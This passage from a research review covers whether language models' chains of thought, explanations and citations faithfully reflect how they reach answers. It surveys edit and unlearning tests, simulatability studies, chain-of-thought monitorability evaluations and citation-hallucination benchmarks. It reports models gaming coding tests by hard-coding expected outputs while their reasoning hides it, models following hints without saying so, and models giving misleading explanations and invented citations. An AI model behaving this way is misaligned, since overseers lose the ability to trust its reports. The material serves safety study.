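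One edit cuts the chain short and has the model answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. The scores below are roughly the average share of edited chains that led to a different answer.

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
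| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model gave nearly the same answers however its chain of thought was altered, and it scored 96% without one. On the algebra problems, it relied on the chain and benefited from it. On LogiQA, edits to the chain often changed the answer even though having a chain barely improved accuracy, so a model can evidently rely on reasoning text that doesn't help it.

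A high score is good evidence that the text influences the answer, but not that the text mentions every other influence. A low score shows only that the model could have reached the same answer without the text. The text might still be accurate if the model worked through those steps internally and then wrote them down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole people has at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2% and chose that option. The experimenters then changed the 24% in the written steps to 20%. The model continued from the altered step, got 6%, found no matching option and chose 4.67%. It was evidently calculating from the written steps, since the question still gave the figure as 24%. The steps don't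 explain the final choice, though, because 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had still chosen 7.2%, the experimenters couldn't have told whether it had ignored the altered step or had corrected the error using the question.

The other two edits test whether the text helps for some reason other than its meaning. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with rows of dots to check whether extra tokens simply give the model more room to compute, and accuracy didn't rise. They also had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the chains, in case the original wording held a hidden code, and accuracy stayed about the same. The paraphrasing result is decent evidence against a code in that model. The dots are weaker evidence against the extra-computation explanation, because the model had never learned to use them.

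On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions without a chain. If so, the same model may depend on its reasoning text for hard questions but not for easy ones, and a single score would not show that difference.

### Right answers after meaningless steps

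Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested what happens when a model learns to write irrelevant text. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a correct path and a trace listing the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, evaluated. A* has exact rules, so a program could check every step the models later wrote. For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace of an unrelated maze.

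Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled traces solved 83.3%, although none of the shuffled-trace model's solutions came with a valid trace. On more open, cave-like mazes, the correct-trace model solved 56.2% and the shuffled-trace model solved 89.1%. Reinforcement learning later raised the correct-trace model's score on these mazes to 89.1% too, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed at about 98% in the model trained on the first kind of maze. A single illegal step invalidates a whole trace, so an invalid trace from these models may still be mostly sound.

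The experiment refutes the common argument that a chain of thought must describe real reasoning because the model does worse without it. It doesn't show that the tokens have no effect on the answer. The main comparison varied the training data and didn't alter the traces when the model answered, so a model may have used an irrelevant trace for intermediate computation. That would also fit the finding that dots didn't help Lanham's model, which had not been trained to use them.

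In other tasks, the written values seem to matter. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing chains to numbers and symbols had little effect on performance, and concludes that their main function is to store intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings by treating the tokens as a record that one forward pass leaves for later passes, and separating this role from what the tokens mean to someone reading them as English. The tokens' role in the computation can match their English meaning, as in the television problem, but an experimenter has to show that it does.

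The length of a reasoning text is no more reliable a guide than its wording. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticises researchers who treat a longer text as a sign of more effort. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' models, text length closely followed difficulty on familiar kinds of maze (a rank correlation of 0.98) but not on an unfamiliar kind (0.02).

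### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a chain leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the model may supply the missing fact again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the weights instead. For each sentence in a chain, they trained a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely. They then had each copy answer the question again without a chain. If any copy changed its answer, they counted the original chain as faithful.

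For Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed the answer for 44% of chains, while inserting mistakes changed it for 18%. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The unlearned copies kept almost all of their general ability and gave the same answers as the original models to about 95% or more of a sample of other questions.

Tutek and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain was unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have reached the answer another way. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step.

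A changed answer in this test suggests that the model uses the knowledge a step expresses, but unlike the text edits, the test doesn't measure whether writing the step affects the answer. The altered models write nothing before answering, and the method applies only to questions the original model answers the same way with and without a chain, which excludes those where writing the steps changed the answer. The controls use other questions, so they can't rule out damage to nearby facts about the same subject. The method also works better for facts than for arithmetic, because it is hard to make a model unlearn "0.24 × 0.3" in one problem without disturbing its arithmetic elsewhere.

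### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Unlearning starts from sentences the model wrote, so it can't reveal anything the model left out. Researchers have to look for that in the model's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the chain placed before the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. This gave them the features that were active at the answer in both runs. They removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the loss of confidence:

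$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer without the shared features})$$

They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Removing the shared features lowered confidence far more than removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, where 50% would mean no relation. The effect also varied by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, so any single reported figure depends on the choice of layers.

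Some of the shared concepts never appeared in the chain. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma 2 9B included one for examination-style text translated from Chinese, but the quoted chain covers the crisis in folk art without mentioning translation or examinations. This is modest evidence of hidden reasoning, because Wang and colleagues removed the features as a set and so didn't show that this one mattered, and few readers would expect a chain to mention it. In the more troubling cosine problem that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model worked backwards from the user's answer.

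### Three properties that come apart

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties that are easy to conflate in a single test. In the paper's notation, $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain of thought and $A$ is the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** someone who sees only the chain has little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
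- **Completeness:** for someone who knows the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain of thought can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary, like the unused chain in which the answer is attributed to the professor. It can also be necessary even though part of the prompt still affects the answer directly.

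A chain can be complete in this sense without mentioning every influence. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write a slanted argument ending in "so the answer is B". The chain determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect, and a different chain would have produced a different answer. The chain therefore meets all three conditions, even though it never mentions the professor. An overseer can use the framework to check whether influence passed through the text, but not whether a reader could recognise it there.

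Jia and colleagues measure necessity in two ways. One blocks the model's access to the chain as it answers and records how far the answer probabilities shift. The other calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. Adding up these sensitivities over the prompt, the chain and the answer gives $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$, and the measure is the chain's share of the total:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

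The second measure needs access to the weights. It may also favour long chains, which have more tokens to add up.

### Testing the tests

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is a weak test, because a measure that ranks two models at random has an even chance of matching the judges. The judges also assessed whether the model acknowledged the hint, which is different from whether its answer depended on the reasoning text.

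Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger reference set, *FaithCoT-Bench*, in which two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models and judged over 300 of them unfaithful. The researchers then scored eleven detection methods by F1, which rewards catching unfaithful chains and penalises false alarms, with a maximum of 100. Inserting mistakes scored 66.7 on Llama 3.1 8B's algebra chains, where random guessing scored 37.4, but 15.4 on GPT-4o-mini's biology chains, where guessing scored 37.5. Methods in which a language model read and judged the chains usually did best.

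That ranking is weaker evidence about the tests than it seems, because the experts couldn't observe the models' reasoning. They relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, so a judge reading the same text has an advantage in matching their labels. Where an intervention and a label disagree, either could be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human ratings measure plausibility applies fully here.

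*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a re-analysis of the benchmark, found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for chains with right and wrong answers, an error the maintainers later corrected. The paper concludes that metric-based detection of unfaithfulness fails when models are wrong, which is when readers most need a warning.

A better check would start from chains already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Zaman and Srivastava, who edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains and checked whether each measure ranked the faithful one higher. This method needs no human labels, but it tests a measure only on the kind of unfaithfulness that the editing creates.

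### Does training for one measure improve the others?

If the tests all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should raise its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

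In 47 of 55 comparisons, training on the unlearning score improved scores on tests that don't change the model's weights. Training on the text edits improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Improvement carried over from one of the four text edits to another in only 96 of 144 comparisons, when chance would give about 72. The gains were small. The largest average gain in the unlearning score from training on a text edit was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

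Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons, so the two tests seem to conflict. A model does well on inserted mistakes if its answer changes when the text changes, and does well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. Training that makes a model more sensitive to its text can therefore make it too sensitive to the exact words. Progress on one of these tests doesn't show progress on faithfulness in general.

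Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the model learned from it. In their most consistent method, only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates. They trained one model this way on ordinary mathematics and then gave it wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with standard training, but when it did, its chain of thought reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. With standard training, that share fell over time.

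They also trained models to repair faulty code, rewarding them for passing a visible set of tests. Many models cheated by hard-coding the expected outputs. Their chains of thought almost never revealed this after standard training, but did so much more often with the new method. The models still cheated, and accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at around 32% under every method.

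## Does the explanation help predict what the model will do?

An explanation that accurately describes how a model decides should help a reader predict its other decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as its main reason. A reader would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. An experimenter can check this just by asking the model about the younger patient, without planting a hint, editing the reasoning text or inspecting the weights.

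Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. An observer may predict well without any explanation, so researchers measure how much the explanation improves the predictions.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
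2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a related question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the related question, and the experimenters score both predictions.

If $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions, then

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

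$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The predictor was wrong 30% of the time without them, so the normalised gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, meaning the explanations removed about 27% of its errors. A rise from 90% to 98% is also a gain of 8 points, but the normalised gain is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. A negative score means the predictor did worse with the explanations than without them.

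If the related questions are too far from the original, the test measures something else. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Asking it next whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what weight it assigns to a dollar bill. Artificial edits can also produce nonsense, such as patients whose medical details contradict one another, so the researchers used real records from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each question had two possible answers. In most datasets, the related question used another record that differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

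### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction. Averaged over five predictors, the normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. The gain for Claude Opus 4.5 was 28%. Explanations from larger Qwen models helped more than those from smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models, and neither did more reasoning effort.

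These averages hide large differences between subjects. The normalised gain was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made prediction worse (Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30%).

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%, but the measured figure was 36%.

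Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a change of answer too often. When the first model kept its answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a switch between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, that fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues rightly treat this correction as a further benefit of explanations, but an explanation could produce it without accurately describing the model's reasons. A general warning that models rarely change their answers over small differences might achieve some of it.

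The score also depends on which model is predicting. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 0.23, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 0.34. The ranking of models by how much their explanations helped was largely the same across predictors, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Why hint tests may stop working

Mayne and colleagues developed this measure because they expect hint tests to become less informative as models improve. A hint test can use only the cases in which a planted cue changes the answer, and cues change better models' answers less often. Tests that look for reasoning errors have the same problem because better models make fewer errors. But a good model should still change its diagnosis when a relevant detail about the patient changes, so a simulatability test will always have cases to use.

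The argument works better as a forecast than as a description of every current model. In Young's 2026 experiments, open-weight reasoning models still switched to the hinted answer in more than a quarter of the runs with a hint. But the argument already applies to some of the best commercial models. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

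### When the explanation points the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors are wrong after seeing it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, with the highest rates in the smallest models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The term is a little strong, because the count doesn't require any predictor to have been right before seeing the explanation, and some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

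The trolley case is more convincing. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the groups, so that continuing straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

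Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. The men die in both versions, which looks more like a preference for sparing women than a reluctance to act. A single pair can't establish that preference, because each model answered each question only once and its answers may have varied by chance. The pair still gives good reason to doubt that the stated principle decided the first answer.

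The wider data don't support the idea that models mislead most about sensitive characteristics such as race and sex. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age had almost no effect on how often the explanation misled every predictor. In the breast cancer questions, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant facts, and that they aren't hiding social bias.

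### Another model's explanation does nearly as well

If an explanation helps because it contains information about the model that wrote it, an explanation by a different model should help less. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

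| Model family | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predict its answers better than another model's explanation did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For example, in one staff turnover question, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed several factors, including low salary and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

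Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It appears even in Gemma 3, which writes no separate reasoning that its explanation could draw on. But a model's explanations could match its behavior even if it had no access to its own workings. For example, a model that gives weight to length of service will tend to mention it when asked for reasons, and will also tend to change its answer when the length of service changes.

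An outsider's explanation, shown in the other column, gave predictors between 88% and 95% of the benefit, although the outsider knew nothing about the model except its answer. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from sensible reasoning about the case, which any competent model could supply.

### People gain confidence more than accuracy

All of those predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They predicted again after reading either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer, not give their own.

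People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700 and a normalised gain of about 0.05. Over the same two rounds, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The abstract describes the improvement as consistent for both people and model judges, which overstates the human result. Some of the extra confidence might come from seeing each question a second time, because everyone did the two rounds in the same order.

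The two model judges gained far more than people did, about 31 points on average for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. These gains aren't directly comparable with the human ones because the judges could abstain when they judged that the answer couldn't be inferred, so part of their gain may come from abstaining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the main judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Results from model judges are therefore weak evidence about human readers.

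Participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped so little. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but often it didn't. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 if all conditions aligned, but the follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell how the model would answer. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

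Predicting a model's next answer and judging whether its current answer is right are different tasks, and an explanation could help with one but not the other.

### Does the form of the explanation matter?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), by the same two researchers, compares chains of thought with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. To produce the attributions, software altered parts of a passage and ranked them by how much the model's answer changed. A template turned the ranking into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Unlike a chain of thought, this explanation comes from an experiment on the model.

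The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single short passage. Three small open-weight models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair. The table shows the gain in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
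| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewriting explanations to read fluently removed most of the benefit of naming the key sentence, so a more readable explanation can be less useful. The chain of thought's large lead over the post-hoc explanation doesn't hold across studies. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, post-hoc explanations helped model judges slightly more than chains of thought did. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than their raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long. A raw chain may contain the relevant reason but make it hard to find.

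One case suggests that the chains in the passage experiment helped by supplying facts about the passage, which would help to predict almost any careful reader's answer. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, and the chain of thought included this fact. GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a date. When given the chain, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B's chains improved the judge's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

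### Prediction without description

An explanation can improve prediction without describing how the model works. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it said that it carried the 1, but it had used a different method. A reader who believed the explanation would still correctly predict the model's answers to other easy sums, because both methods give the right total. Only sums on which the two methods give different answers could expose the mismatch.

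An explanation can also be faithful without helping to predict what the model will do next. A chain of thought that includes the slip 17 × 4 = 58 may show exactly how the model reached a wrong total, but it may not help predict the model's next multiplication, because the slip may never recur.

Mayne and colleagues defend their principle by comparing it to established methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour near a particular input. People judge those methods by how well they predict, and users often want explanations so that they can predict what a model will do. This is a good argument for measuring simulatability, but it doesn't justify the paper's equating a normalised gain of 1 with perfect faithfulness, since explanations from other model families get nearly the same scores. Hong and Roth are more careful and state that an explanation can improve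 prediction while being persuasive or written after the fact.

Failed predictions are more informative about faithfulness than successful ones. Many false accounts of a model would predict its next answer correctly, but an accurate account of a stable rule shouldn't fail when the rule clearly applies. The trolley case is therefore stronger evidence against GPT-5.2's explanation than an ordinary success is for another explanation.

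### Asking for less than faithfulness

Developers who oversee AI agents usually want to know something narrower than how the model reached its answer, such as whether it cheated on a test or acted on a biased cue. Monitorability is how well an observer, called a monitor, can infer specified properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI also applies the term to inferences from other evidence, such as the model's actions. Monitorability concerns what the model did on a given occasion, unlike simulatability, which concerns its answers to new questions.

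Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitorability matters more than faithfulness. They describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't completely faithful because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor capable of the same step can easily follow it. They conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement for a useful safety check. They also consider complete faithfulness hard or even impossible to measure, whereas an experimenter can often establish independently whether a model cheated and check the monitor's verdict against that.

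Monitorability requires that the text contain the relevant information and that the monitor be able to understand it. A chain of thought written in a private shorthand could therefore be faithful but not monitorable.

This change of target makes sense for oversight, and it avoids much of the dispute over whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful or just incomplete. But a good score covers only the properties that someone thought to test. A chain could reliably reveal cheating but give a false account of why the model preferred one diagnosis to another, so a patient who wants to know the reason for the diagnosis still needs a faithful explanation.

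### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 test environments. They fall into three groups:

- **Intervention:** the experimenter changes something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
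- **Outcome property:** the experimenter can reliably check something about the result, such as whether the code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to infer it.

The score, which *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, calls g-mean², is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything as cheating scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

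OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models are fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains generally made monitoring easier. But monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs.

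The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also made monitoring easier. Most of that benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the answer. Similarly, Young found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their answers.

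The suite has some of the weaknesses of earlier tests. OpenAI acknowledges that as models misbehave less in tests, there will be fewer cases to detect, which is the vanishing signal problem again. In the intervention group, random variation between samples can also look like a real effect. In one evaluation, monitorability seemed to fall late in training, and Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to such variation on questions where the intervention had probably done nothing. They now use some of the samples to select questions and the rest to calculate the score. With that change, too few valid questions remained at the later stages of training to report a score.

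### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower than in earlier models. Most of the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that often lacked the evidence a monitor needs, and more of its chains were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

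An empty chain contains no false statements, so false reasons aren't the main explanation for the difference. In a few environments, though, the difference persisted in longer chains. In one, which involved health questions, the patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in the same environment mentioned the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so the decline didn't extend to them.

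Astra can also do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra solves half of the mathematics competition problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's result may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because a model that can do more in a single forward pass needs to write out its steps for fewer problems.

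OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. It calls the ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

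## Does the cited source support the claim, and was it used?

A citation points to a document outside the model, so a reader can check part of it by reading that document, whereas testing whether a chain of thought is faithful takes an experiment. The cited source may not exist, it may exist but not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the model never relied on it. A reader can detect the first two problems by looking up the source and reading it, but can't tell that way whether the model relied on it.

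### Counting correct citations

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traces the formal definition of support to Rashkin and colleagues (2023), who called it attribution to identified sources. A claim is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [claim]." The claim doesn't have to be true. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong date for a battle, a chatbot that repeats the date and cites the encyclopedia has cited it correctly, even though the answer is wrong.

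Researchers summarise support with two scores:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims with adequate support from their citations}}{\text{all claims that need a citation}}$$

Suppose a chatbot makes five claims about an imaginary town library and gives four citations.

| Claim | Cited source | What the source contains |
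|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931 | A | An opening date of 1931 |
| Maria Holt designed it | B | Holt's name, as architect |
| It closed for repairs in 1984 | C | A closure in 1986 |
| It reopened in 1990 | D | A reopening date of 1990 |
| It holds 80,000 books | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 0.75. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 0.6. If the chatbot dropped its citation to source C, precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay at 0.6, although the wrong date would still be in the answer. Recall would rise to 3/4, or 0.75, if the evaluator decided that the number of books needed no citation, and researchers differ on which claims need one.

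Trivial citations can also inflate precision. Wallat and colleagues describe a system that was asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The system attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to the answer, "three months".

Most evaluators use a language model or an entailment model (a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another) to judge whether a source supports a claim, rather than reading the sources themselves.

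### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address didn't load, they checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

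Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses didn't load, and 3.0% to 13.3% were also missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues count this second group as invented and call its rate a lower bound. But the true rate could also be lower, because the archive is incomplete and some of the missing pages may have been real.

They found that deep research agents, which run many searches to write a long report, invented a higher share of their addresses than models with ordinary web search (10.7% against 4.8%). The gap is mostly due to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which produced nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's Deep Research had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models.

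The share of web addresses that don't load also varies by subject. In a separate test on questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for healthcare questions didn't load, compared with 4.0% for mathematics.

Dead links are probably the easiest citation error to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and ended below 1% for the other two. However, the paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as likely hallucinated, which seems inconsistent with the 0.6%. The tool could not classify roughly 10% to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocked automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may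 do better.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Liu and colleagues (2023) found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by the AI search engines of the time. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model searched the web and wrote cited reports, and language-model judges compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims that cited them.

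The scoring is strict. A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, even if it applies only to the last one. The judges also consider each source separately, so two pages that support a claim only when combined both fail. Even so, a reader who takes a working link to a relevant page as a sign of accuracy will often be wrong.

Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models searched more. The judges found support for 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it could make at most two tool calls, but only 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Models may also make more detailed claims after more searches, and detailed claims are harder to support.

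Scores on another benchmark, which asks for syntheses of scientific literature, vary just as widely. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, report these results:

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| DeepRubric-8B | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% |

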